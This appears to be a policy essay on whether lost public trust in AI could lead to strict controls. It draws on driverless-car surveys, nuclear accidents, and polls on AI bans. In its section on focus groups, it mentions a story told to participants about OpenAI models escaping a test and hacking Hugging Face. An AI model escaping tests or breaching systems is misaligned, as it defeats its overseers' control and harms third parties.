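*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports the rise from 63% to 73% after Tempe. The rise was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64%. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, a Cars.com article, gives the 71% figure for the following year.

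Fear of riding in a car is close to perceived safety, the one measure that did not recover in the survey by Tapiro and colleagues. This may explain why these figures seem to contradict the quick recovery they found on other measures. People may have accepted the technology again in general but still not want to ride in the cars.

The series also gives reason not to attribute too much to any one crash. Fear had fallen by 15 points in the year before Tempe, and even after the crash it was lower than in early 2017. The largest rise came between 2022 and 2023, when no single crash became as famous as Tempe. Fear rose from 55% to 68% in that period, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. By 2025 it had fallen to six in ten, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025).

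Much of the worry about driverless vehicles existed before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident* reports that in May 2017, 54% of adults were worried about these vehicles and 56% did not want to ride in one. A poll taken only after the crash would have made it look as if the crash had caused all of this worry.

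The newer evidence is mixed. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and private self-driving cars over those years, but more comfortable with fully automated trains. They had therefore not lost confidence in automation generally. Their most common concern was a malfunction.

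The American public's impression of Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, got worse in 2026 while more people considered using it, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026). Opinion and use have diverged in the same way for chatbots. Most people still judge robotaxis without having ridden in one. In a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, most were skeptical of the cars' safety, but only 5% had recently ridden in one (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

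### Mistakes and cover-ups

When a company makes a mistake, people may doubt its competence. If they learn that it knew about a harm and hid it, they doubt its integrity and everything else it has told them, including its assurances that other products are safe.

In Slovic's 1993 data, three of the five pieces of news that lowered trust most involved deception at the plant: falsified records, a covered-up problem, and lies to the government. A serious accident that the staff brought under control lowered trust very little by comparison.

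Eiser and White describe an experiment that separates the two kinds of loss. Participants read about eight events at a nuclear plant. In each, the managers had detected a real danger, missed one, warned of a danger that did not exist, or correctly judged that all was well, and had been either open or secretive about it. Trust fell heavily only when managers missed a danger and hid it. It fell much less when they admitted the error, even though the error was serious. They had ignored corrosion in a storage tank, which then released toxic material.

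The most surprising result concerned needless warnings. When managers shut down the plant and alerted residents because of a faulty warning system, trust in them went up, by more than when they openly dealt with a real danger. People seem to have taken the mistake as a sign that the managers would put safety first. (It would probably not work many times in a row.)

Eiser and White found similar patterns for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and new medicines. White and Johnson combined seven studies by two research teams in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (2010) and confirmed that people judge managers on their ability to spot danger, their caution when unsure, and their openness. But these studies deal with hypothetical managers or stated attitudes, and people may react more strongly to a cover-up described briefly in a study than to one they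 come across in the news.

Real cases are harder to interpret. In AAA's 2024 survey, its first after the robotaxi company Cruise withheld information about a crash from regulators, fear of riding in self-driving cars was slightly lower than a year earlier. But AAA asked about fear of the cars, and a cover-up may mainly damage trust in the company.

If integrity matters this much, monitoring protects public confidence in an AI company only when the company is also willing to publish what it finds, because keeping quiet about a harm it has found is a cover-up.

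### Slow harms without a dramatic moment

Slow harms are unlikely to lower trust in the way the Tempe crash did, because they give the media less to amplify. But the sudden discovery of a slow harm can have the same effect as an accident. Kasperson and colleagues count a report that industrial chemicals were depleting the ozone layer as an event with high signal value, although the damage had built up over years.

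Two of their other examples fit AI well. When scientists argue over whether a study of health effects is valid, people may conclude that the experts don't understand the hazard. When regulators say that a contaminant poses only a very low risk, people may conclude that the regulators don't care about those who will be harmed, or don't understand the long-term effects. A company that answers worries about chatbot dependence by saying that the average effect is tiny could give the same impression, even though studies so far have found a tiny average effect. The examples from Kasperson and colleagues are hypotheses that they did not test.

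Studies of slow hazards give mixed results. Bearth and Siegrist cite work in which people who heard about the risks of nanotechnology lost trust in the industry's leaders, even though no accident had happened. They also cite a study of public opinion over time, which found that media reports about the risks of genetically modified food did not affect trust in regulators. Eiser and White describe experiments on food coloring in which bad news affected trust more than good news did, but only among people who already disliked such additives.

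Slow harms give companies and officials more time to learn the truth and hide it. The tobacco industry denied for decades what its own research had confirmed, whereas a company can hardly conceal that its car has hit somebody. Governments can also lose trust this way. British ministers had assured the public that beef was safe before scientists linked mad cow disease to human deaths. Slow harms are therefore more likely to damage trust through betrayal than through shock. This would make early disclosure more valuable, and technical repairs somewhat less valuable, than the argument about backlash usually assumes.

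Nobody seems to have tested this directly for AI. Researchers could do so fairly cheaply by telling some people that a chatbot had made its users lonelier, telling others that the company had also known about it for three years, and asking both groups about their trust again a few months later.

### When trust comes back by itself

The quick recovery of trust after Tempe weakens the argument about backlash. Legislatures seldom pass a law within a month. If trust in a technology returns that fast, a single discovery will rarely lead to strict controls unless something else keeps attention on the issue. Lingering doubts about safety, campaigners or further revelations might do this.

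Repeated bad news could have a larger effect. Suppose each story lowers confidence by 10 points and half of the remaining loss disappears every two weeks. Four weeks after a single story, confidence would be down by only 2.5 points. But if a new story broke every two weeks, the losses would build up until confidence was 20 points down just after each one (10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20). A slow harm could produce news like this, with a study one month and a lawsuit the next. However, people may get used to such stories, which would fit the flat trend in American concern about AI since 2023.

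It is also easy to give remediation too much credit when trust recovers quickly. Uber suspended its tests in four cities after the crash, and trust in self-driving cars returned within weeks. The suspension may have helped, but trust might have returned anyway as the story left the news. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar incidents in which companies did and did not act.

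## How lost trust becomes a demand for strict controls

People who stop trusting a chatbot can stop using it. For the argument about backlash to hold, they must also want the government to restrict the chatbot for everybody, including those who still like it. It isn't obvious why they would, especially if they distrust the government too. Yet two-thirds of Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI effectively, and about as many want more regulation.

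### Wanting rules from a distrusted government

*Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 paper by the economists Aghion, Algan and colleagues, suggests that people compare a corrupt or incompetent regulator with letting companies do as they please. If they think the companies are dishonest, they may prefer even a bad regulator to none.

Their mathematical model shows how this could be rational. In the model, anyone can start a business, but only some people are honest. Honest people's businesses harm nobody, while dishonest people's businesses do more damage, for example through pollution, than anything they could produce is worth. People vote on whether officials should control who may start a business. The officials come from the same population, so some of them sell permits for bribes. The honest officials turn everyone away because they can't tell which applicants are honest.

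Suppose everybody is dishonest, including officials. Each business produces something worth between 0 and 1, or 0.5 on average, and does damage of 1.5. Without regulation, everyone starts a business, and society loses 1 per person (0.5 − 1.5 = −1). With regulation, the officials, who care only about bribes, demand 0.5 from each business because that earns them the most. The less productive half of the businesses can't afford the bribe, so they never start. The other half produce 0.75 each on average, so society loses only 0.375 per person (0.5 × (0.75 − 1.5) = −0.375).

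More generally, let α be the share of people who are honest and e the damage done by a dishonest person's business. Ignoring a tiny bonus that the model gives honest producers, society gains 0.5 − (1 − α)e per person without regulation and ½(1 − α)²(0.75 − e) with it. If e is 1.5, regulation is better when fewer than about 63% of people are honest. Above that level, regulation is worse because society loses too much from the honest businesses it turns away. In the model, distrust and regulation also reinforce each other, because people who expect to need permits have more to gain from learning to pay and take bribes.

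Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries, using surveys that asked whether most people can be trusted. Distrust accounted for about a third of the differences in how many steps a person must complete to open a business legally. Nordic and English-speaking countries tended to have high trust and few steps. The pattern did not hold among poor countries alone.

The comparisons of people within the same country are more relevant to AI. People who had no confidence in major companies wanted the government to take more responsibility, by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Having no confidence in civil servants made no clear difference. In former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about three percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, even though it would give that government far more power.

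This helps explain why so many Americans want AI rules from a government they don't trust. But the effects are small, and Aghion and colleagues say only that their evidence is consistent with distrust causing the demand for regulation. They also studied a general distrust that parents pass on to their children, which is different from losing trust in a company because of something it did.

In the model, honest officials refuse every business only because they can't tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. If regulators learned from monitoring which AI products were doing damage, they would have less reason to ban all of them, even if the public never heard about the monitoring.

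### The public as a thermostat

General distrust changes slowly, so it can't easily explain why demand for regulation rises and falls from year to year. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed a simple model of those movements. The public's demand for more of a policy (R) is the level it prefers (P*) minus the level it thinks it has (P):

R = P* − P

Suppose people rate the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 10. They want an 8 and think they have a 3, so their demand for stricter rules is 5. If new safeguards raise the perceived level to 6, demand falls to 2. A scandal might then persuade people that they need a 9, and demand would rise to 3. Without the safeguards, the same scandal would have raised demand to 6.

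A scandal can also raise demand by changing P. People who assumed that somebody was checking AI products for harm may learn from the news that nobody was. In the example, demand would then rise even if they wanted the same rules as before.

The model supports the case for acting early, provided that people notice the action. Wlezien tested it on American opinion about federal spending between 1977 and 1991, using surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much or too little. When Congress raised the defense budget by 1% after inflation, the balance of opinion in favor of spending more on defense fell by 2.7 points. For social programs such as health and education, people responded mainly to the total budget, and by only 0.18 points for each 1%. He found no reliable response for crime, foreign aid or space exploration, probably because people heard and cared less about those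 budgets.

A chatbot company's safety measures probably get even less public attention than the space budget. If a company quietly fixes a harm, its users are safer, but P and the demand for rules stay the same. Wlezien also found that people reacted to budget decisions but showed no separate reaction when the government spent the money. If people react to AI policy the same way, passing a law could calm the public before the law has protected anyone, and a weak law might calm them nearly as well as a strong one.

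The thermostat model also suggests that a backlash could correct itself. If legislators passed stricter rules than the public wanted, R would become negative and people would ask for looser ones. But this corrects only laws that are stricter than the public prefers. If people greatly overestimate a danger, P* is too high, and a law much too strict for the harm could remain popular for years.

Applying the model to AI requires caution. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that it fits issues that divide the political parties, and that opinion on other issues follows different patterns. The parties differ only modestly on AI. Researchers also can't observe P* directly, and AI policy has no equivalent of the defense budget to show how much regulation there is. Finally, the model has a single scale from less policy to more, so it can't show whether people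 who want stricter rules want safety tests or a ban.

### Trust and perceived danger

Surveys suggest that support for bans depends mostly on how dangerous people think AI is. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers from 1,099 American adults in mid-2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, support averaged 4.7 across bans on AI smarter than humans, the data centers that could train it, and the development of sentient machines.

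The researchers then estimated how support changed with each attitude, holding constant the other attitudes and characteristics such as age, sex and politics. The figures below give the change in support, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation rise in an attitude.

| Attitude | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |
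| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |

The 0.59 figure for perceived risk equals about one point on the seven-point scale, a large difference for a survey of this kind. The figures for trust are much smaller.

The measure of trust in government consisted mostly of questions about whether governments are able to regulate AI, and before the adjustments it had almost no relationship with support for bans. On the one question directly about trust, people who trusted governments more were less likely to want bans. They also tended to trust AI and the companies that make it, and the relationship became positive only after the researchers adjusted for this. So it is true only in a narrow statistical sense that trust in government raises support for bans. Many people who want AI banned don't much trust the government that would have to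 ban it, as Aghion and colleagues would expect.

Trust in AI companies had no significant relationship with support for bans once the researchers adjusted for perceived risk. Trust may still matter, because if losing trust in a company makes people think its products are more dangerous, adjusting for perceived risk hides that effect. Before the adjustment, people with more trust in the companies were less likely to support either bans or a slowdown. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites an earlier American study with a similar result, in which people who trusted technology companies more preferred to let them regulate themselves.

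Causation could also run the other way, with people distrusting AI companies because they already think AI is dangerous. Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causation. Their risk questions also covered human extinction and harm to future generations, so some people who scored high may have been thinking of disasters in films rather than slow harm.

More recent evidence from other countries also links support for regulation to perceived danger. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a risk were more likely to say that it requires regulation. Trust in technology companies and trust in government made no significant difference, but this analysis also adjusted for perceived risk, which could hide an effect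 of trust in the same way. People who knew more about AI were more in favor of regulation, which counts against the view that the demand comes from ignorance.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imaginary regulations. The researchers randomly varied whether each regulation aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write it, and whether it would be national or international. People chose regulations aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. The preference for safety was clear in every country except China, where it was too small to be statistically significant.

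Overall, people slightly preferred governments to companies for writing the rules, though Brazilians slightly preferred companies. For AI in the workplace, people in the seven countries taken together had no clear preference. That is surprising, because job loss is the slow harm people most expect, and it would occur in the workplace. The experiment shows that people want AI regulation to put safety first, but it did not include a ban, so it does not show how strict they would want the rules to be.

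### What bad news does

In June 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke ran an experiment with 1,985 Americans to test whether bad news makes people want stricter controls (*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read about campaigns that used AI, either to deceive voters, to do routine office work or to reach voters. The fourth group read nothing.

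The researchers then asked whether powerful AI systems "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". Of the people who had read about deception, 38% agreed, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing. Each group had about 500 people, so the true effect could plausibly be from 3 to 15 percentage points. The people who had read about deception were also more likely to feel they were losing personal control.

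In a second experiment, Jungherr and colleagues tested whom 4,451 people would blame for deceptive uses of AI. They told some participants that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively and others that Republican candidates had. Opinions of the accused party did not fall noticeably, even among its opponents. Democrats became more supportive of halting AI, whichever party was accused.

This is the best evidence that bad news about AI can create demand for controls much broader than the harm. A politician used AI to lie, and some people then wanted to stop all powerful AI, including systems unrelated to elections. It is also a severe case of spillover, because an AI company could lose public support over the actions of people it doesn't control. Jungherr and colleagues worry that parties have little reason to stop this deception, since the public blames the technology instead of them.

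But the experiment tested deception in a campaign, which is deliberate and has an obvious culprit, rather than a slow harm. People answered the question about a halt soon after reading the text, and they were not offered a milder rule as an alternative. Many may have been expressing anger about deception more than a considered view about whether AI research should stop.

The effects of such messages can disappear quickly. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy, or no statement.

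Of those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups. (There had been an American presidential election and the collapse of a German government in the meantime, which may have pushed AI out of people's minds.)

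Wanting politicians to intervene also didn't make people more willing to act themselves. Battiston and colleagues offered participants a choice of three real Change.org petitions, one favoring AI, one favoring protection from it, and one balanced. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, while the optimistic and balanced statements lowered it by about three percentage points. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition on the site, and about half of those chose the balanced one.

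The optimistic and balanced statements reduced mobilization, but the pessimistic one left it roughly unchanged, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilization. The pessimistic statement, which is the one that matters for the argument about backlash, made more people want intervention but did not make them more willing to campaign for it. The proposals in the study included taxing robots, regulating AI more strictly and breaking up large technology companies, but not banning AI.

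People may respond more strongly to real events than to a politician's statement. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans to find messages that would win support for AI safety rules. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round, warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic persuaded many liberals, but not conservatives, that AI could cause a catastrophe.

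For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story made catastrophic risks seem plausible to people who might otherwise have dismissed them as scaremongering.

The groups reacted very differently to a slow harm. Participants in the first round were not very concerned by the claim that AI is making people dumber, because those who used AI didn't think it was happening to them. They did worry about children. People who lose a skill gradually are unlikely to notice, which fits this reaction. It suggests that slow harms to adults may produce little demand for controls until somebody can identify a victim.

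Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly. Both groups were still willing to accept the rules.

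Focus groups are weak evidence about the public as a whole. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it changed other messages between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not account for the whole effect. It also did not ask about banning AI.

### What people compare a ban with

Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, polled 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%.

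The same thing happened with local data centers. 57% of voters chose a ban when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, but 38% chose a ban with the same wording when the alternative included safeguards.

| Proposed ban | Alternative offered | Support for the ban (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt to powerful AI | None | 29 | Jungherr and colleagues |
| Immediate halt, after reading about deception | None | 38 | Jungherr and colleagues |
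| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 21 | AI Policy Institute |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63 | AI Policy Institute |
| Ban on a local data center | Data center with safeguards | 38 | AI Policy Institute |
| Ban on a local data center | Data center without AI rules | 57 | AI Policy Institute |

The simplest explanation is that a typical voter likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least. If so, companies that defeat moderate rules could be making a ban more popular. Many people who choose a ban over no regulation would probably stop supporting it if they were offered much weaker rules. This route to strict controls differs from the one in the backlash argument because it requires only that the public has no moderate option, not that anyone discovers a harm or loses trust.

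The percentages are only a rough guide to voters' views. The AI Policy Institute, which wants safety rules, chose how to describe each option. It made the standards sound attractive by telling voters they would address extreme risks such as biological weapons. The proposed ban was fairly mild, since it covered only systems more powerful than today's and would end once research had proved them safe. The voters were also volunteers from online panels, which makes the poll less reliable.

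In the data center result, the safeguards included job protections, such as retraining workers, as well as AI safety rules, so some voters may have dropped their support for the ban because of the retraining. The safeguards did not cover a data center's electricity use or noise, which may be why as many as 38% still wanted the ban.

Even the line between a ban and a condition can be unclear to voters. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. If nobody can show that yet, this amounts to a ban for now, much like the temporary ban that only 21% preferred to mandatory standards. The results probably differ because people could agree with the first statement without giving anything up, whereas the other question made them choose. Campaigners on either side can therefore cite a large majority for or against something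 close to a ban.

### Who wants a ban

In Bullock and colleagues' data, age, sex, income, politics and similar characteristics explained only 6% of the variation in support for bans. Adding trust raised this to 20%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. Women and older people were somewhat more likely to support bans, but perceived risk predicted support much better than sex or age did.

Party differences have varied with the question, and perhaps with who was in power. In 2023, under a Democratic president, conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans than liberals. In the second experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, in June 2024, when a Democrat was still president, 39% of Republicans who had read nothing about deception wanted a halt to powerful AI, compared with 28% of Democrats. In 2026, under a Republican president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want to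 ban a data center without AI rules, by 63% to 49%. The questions were too different for a proper comparison, but people may be readier to support a ban when they don't trust the party that would otherwise oversee AI.

About one in five people in the June 2026 poll wanted a ban even when they could have strict standards. It is unclear whether lost trust was the reason, because the evidence that losing trust in a company makes people want its products banned is so far correlational. The experiments show that bad news can raise support for a halt or for political intervention, but it may do so by making AI seem more dangerous rather than by reducing trust. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing whether news of a cover-up makes people choose a ban over strict standards.

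## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

A majority can want stricter rules for years without getting them. People who expect a backlash against AI usually cite nuclear power and genetically modified crops, two technologies where the public seems to have got its way. Both industries stalled in at least some countries, but it is much less clear that neglected harm or lost trust was the cause.

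### When an event changes the law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon explained why public demand often fails to change policy. He argued that policy changes when officials recognize a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and politicians have a reason to act, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, so people who want a change prepare their proposal in advance and wait for a window to open.

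Disasters often open these windows. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) uses the term "focusing event" for something sudden, rare and harmful that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Birkland found that the response depended heavily on who was already pressing for action. Congress discussed ways to reduce future damage after big earthquakes, because seismologists and engineers had been pressing for them, but mostly discussed relief money after hurricanes.

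The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill shows how much a ready proposal matters. Since the 1970s, Congress had argued about who should pay for oil spills without passing a comprehensive law. It did so 17 months after the tanker ran aground in Alaska, taking much of the text from earlier bills.

A slow harm does not happen on a particular date, so it can open a policy window only when another event, such as a document leak, a trial or an official announcement, takes the place of a disaster.

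### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, puts the dose to people within 16 km at about 0.08 millisieverts, roughly what Europeans get from natural sources in two weeks. She reports that no study has found health effects.

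The same valve problem had occurred 18 months earlier at another American plant, Davis-Besse. Engineers asked for a warning to go to all similar plants, but it got lost in the bureaucracy.

Officials gave inconsistent accounts of the Three Mile Island accident, and about 40% of the people living within 15 miles left, according to Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020). In CBS News polls quoted in *Three Mile Island and the Exaggerated Risk of Nuclear Power*, support for building new nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, and to 34% after Chernobyl. Some of the drop between 1977 and 1979 may have come before the accident.

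The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, paused new operating licenses for about a year. It then required better training and emergency plans, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Apart from the pause, these measures set conditions on running reactors, and Congress never banned new ones.

Sweden went further in its formal policy. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided to close all the country's reactors by 2010. Csereklyei cites research concluding that there would have been no referendum without Three Mile Island, but that the parties' short-term interests drove the decision to hold one. The government continued to let new plants load fuel, and in 2010, when the last reactor was supposed to close, parliament voted to allow replacements.

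The Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 was far worse. Operators in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine still spinning after a shutdown could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They bypassed safety systems and pulled out nearly all the control rods, which slow the reaction. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods briefly sped up the reaction because of a design flaw that Soviet engineers had known about since 1983. The accident killed dozens of people, and experts attribute up to 4,000 cases of thyroid cancer to it.

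The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents about the Chernobyl accident. Other countries found out after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites Finnish polls in which favorable views of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% and unfavorable views rose from 32% to 44%.

After the Chernobyl accident, Italy held a referendum in 1987 and closed all four of its reactors, and Finland put off building a new one. Sweden refused to speed up its closures despite heavy public pressure. Within five months of the accident, governments agreed on two treaties, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents and the other helping them assist each other.

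In March 2011 an earthquake sent a 14-meter wave into the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The plant's defenses were built for a 5.7-meter wave, and its reactor buildings stood 10 meters above the sea. The wave destroyed the backup generators, the cooling failed, and hydrogen explosions released radioactive material. Japanese engineers had worried during construction that the generators were placed too low, but the operating company followed the American supplier's design.

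After the Fukushima accident, Japan halted its plans for new reactors. Germany shut its older reactors immediately and closed its last reactors in April 2023. The German case is close to a textbook policy window, because a plan was ready and important state elections were weeks away. A German government had agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and a later one had reversed that decision only months before the accident. China and South Korea, which are much closer to Fukushima, went on building reactors. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, described a review that found clear policy changes mainly in Western Europe, while most countries with nuclear power or plans for it stayed interested.

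American support for nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, according to Gallup polls that Makarin and colleagues cite. Oil and gas were cheap by 2016, which may have contributed to the fall as much as the 2011 Fukushima accident did.

All three events were accidents rather than long-term harms, and each followed a warning that nobody had acted on. Chernobyl also involved deliberate concealment. The clearest slow harm in the industry's history is probably lung cancer among uranium miners, whom the United States began to compensate under a 1990 law. Those cancers never turned the public against reactors as the accidents did.

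### The 72% claim

The Just Security article that warns of an AI Chernobyl links Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide and says that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. The figures probably come from the work of the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann, 2011) analyzed 123 countries from 1965 to 2000 and concluded that major accidents make countries substantially less likely to build reactors, especially democracies and countries without nuclear plants.

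Fuhrmann used a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how a country's chance of building a plant depends on conditions such as its wealth, its reliance on imported energy and whether one of the accidents has happened. For example, a 72% fall would reduce a country's chance of starting a plant in a given year from 10% to 2.8%.

That is different from a 72% fall in construction. If ten countries start one reactor each in one year, and five countries start two each in the next, the number of new reactors stays the same but the share of countries building them halves.

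A more serious problem is that, in a model comparing the years before and after 1979, the effects of other changes around that time can appear to be effects of the accident unless the model controls for them. Fuhrmann considered economic development and energy security as explanations, but apparently not interest rates or the growth of electricity demand, both of which changed sharply in the 1970s.

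Csereklyei reached a different result by measuring how much generating capacity 31 countries began to build each year from 1965 to 2009, controlling for each country's energy consumption and its construction the year before. Three Mile Island had no detectable effect worldwide (coefficient −0.02, p = 0.92), but it had a large negative effect in the United States. Chernobyl had a clear negative effect worldwide (coefficient −0.82).

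She takes the Chernobyl figure to mean that new capacity would have been 82% higher without the accident. But her model uses logarithms, so −0.82 implies that construction was about 56% lower than otherwise expected (e^−0.82 ≈ 0.44). This estimate is still rough, because she had to add one megawatt to every capacity figure to handle the many years in which a country started no construction.

Her method also had a weakness. She estimated from the data how long each accident's effect lasted in each country, which meant trying 30,504 combinations per country. Some results were absurd, such as one implying that a little-known accident at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969 held back construction in China until 2004. Csereklyei herself calls such results highly questionable.

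Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (*Failing the formative phase*, 2021) studied why more countries never adopted nuclear power. They found that accidents played only a minor part. Countries were more likely to connect a first large reactor to the grid if they had big economies, fast-growing electricity demand, a need to import energy and close ties to a supplier such as the United States or the Soviet Union. By the early 1990s, few countries without reactors still met these conditions.

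| Study | What it measured | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Chance that a country builds, 123 countries | Large fall | Large fall |
| Csereklyei | New capacity started, 31 countries | No worldwide effect | Large fall |
| Brutschin and colleagues | First large reactor, 79 countries | Minor | Minor |
| Makarin and colleagues | Growth in operating reactors, 34 countries | Not estimated | Slower growth, mostly in democracies |

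The evidence for a worldwide effect is much stronger for Chernobyl than for Three Mile Island. An accident may do more to stop countries with reactors from expanding than to deter countries that have none, although Fuhrmann found the opposite.

### American orders before 1979

In the United States, where Three Mile Island should have mattered most, the market for new reactors had collapsed before the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?*, found that utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all the cancellations came before 1979.

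The main reason was probably that electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Until the early 1970s it grew by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles demand in ten years. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3% a year, which would take 23 years to double it. Utilities normally want 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak times. They had 35% more in 1975, and the surplus stayed above 30% into the 1980s. With that much spare capacity, utilities had little reason to order more plants, whatever the public thought of reactors.

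Reactors were also becoming more expensive. Companies had rushed to build large ones before learning much from smaller ones, and they sometimes began construction with only a tenth of the design finished. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no accident like Three Mile Island. Then interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that earns nothing until it is complete. Csereklyei found no significant effect of interest rates, but she had full data for only a few countries. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put an abandoned plant in Washington State on the cover of one report, after its owners had spent $2.1 billion and built 60% of it.

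The accident still led to new safety rules that delayed reactors under construction and made them more expensive. Utilities cancelled nearly 100 orders afterwards, though no one can say how many they would have cancelled anyway. But 49 reactors begun before the accident opened in the 1980s and 1990s, according to the Thornburgh Forum (2012), a public policy forum at the University of Pittsburgh. Koomey and Hultman conclude that the other causes together affected new orders more than the accident did. They add that what the accident revealed justified some tightening of the rules.

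The Three Mile Island accident may have mattered more later. No American company began building a new reactor until the 2010s, although electricity demand had caught up with capacity long before. Without the accident, utilities might have ordered reactors in the 1990s, though cheap natural gas and competitive electricity markets would still have discouraged them.

### Who gained from Chernobyl

Makarin and colleagues studied how public fear after Chernobyl became policy. After 1986, growth in the number of operating reactors slowed by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year in democracies, and by at most 0.3 in other countries.

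The timing does not fit their explanation well. Reactors take five years or more to build, so those due to open in 1987 had been under construction since the early 1980s at the latest. A collapse in new orders after Chernobyl would have shown up in the 1990s. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an abstract from the same project, attributes the decline to longer construction delays in democracies, which could have reduced openings sooner. Even so, some of the slowdown must reflect decisions companies made before the accident.

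The more original part of their research examines who gained from the fear. They studied 37,203 votes in the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014, along with donations from fossil fuel companies, which compete with nuclear power. They compared each member's votes at different times. When members received more fossil fuel money, they voted against nuclear power less often before Chernobyl and more often after it. The loss of pro-nuclear votes was concentrated in bills with close results, and the companies also increased their donations.

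After the Chernobyl accident, American newspapers that already carried more fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles than other papers did. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal miners. Members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy after the accident. They did not speak more about other threats to public safety, which suggests that they were concerned about miners' jobs.

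None of this proves that the money changed votes, because companies may have given more to politicians who had already turned against nuclear power. American utilities had also stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl, so Congress can't have caused the original collapse.

Still, the findings fit Kingdon's theory well. Fear created an opportunity to change policy, and groups that stood to gain from stricter policy were ready to use it. If demand becomes law this way, whether a technology has organized opponents may matter more than how much trust it loses.

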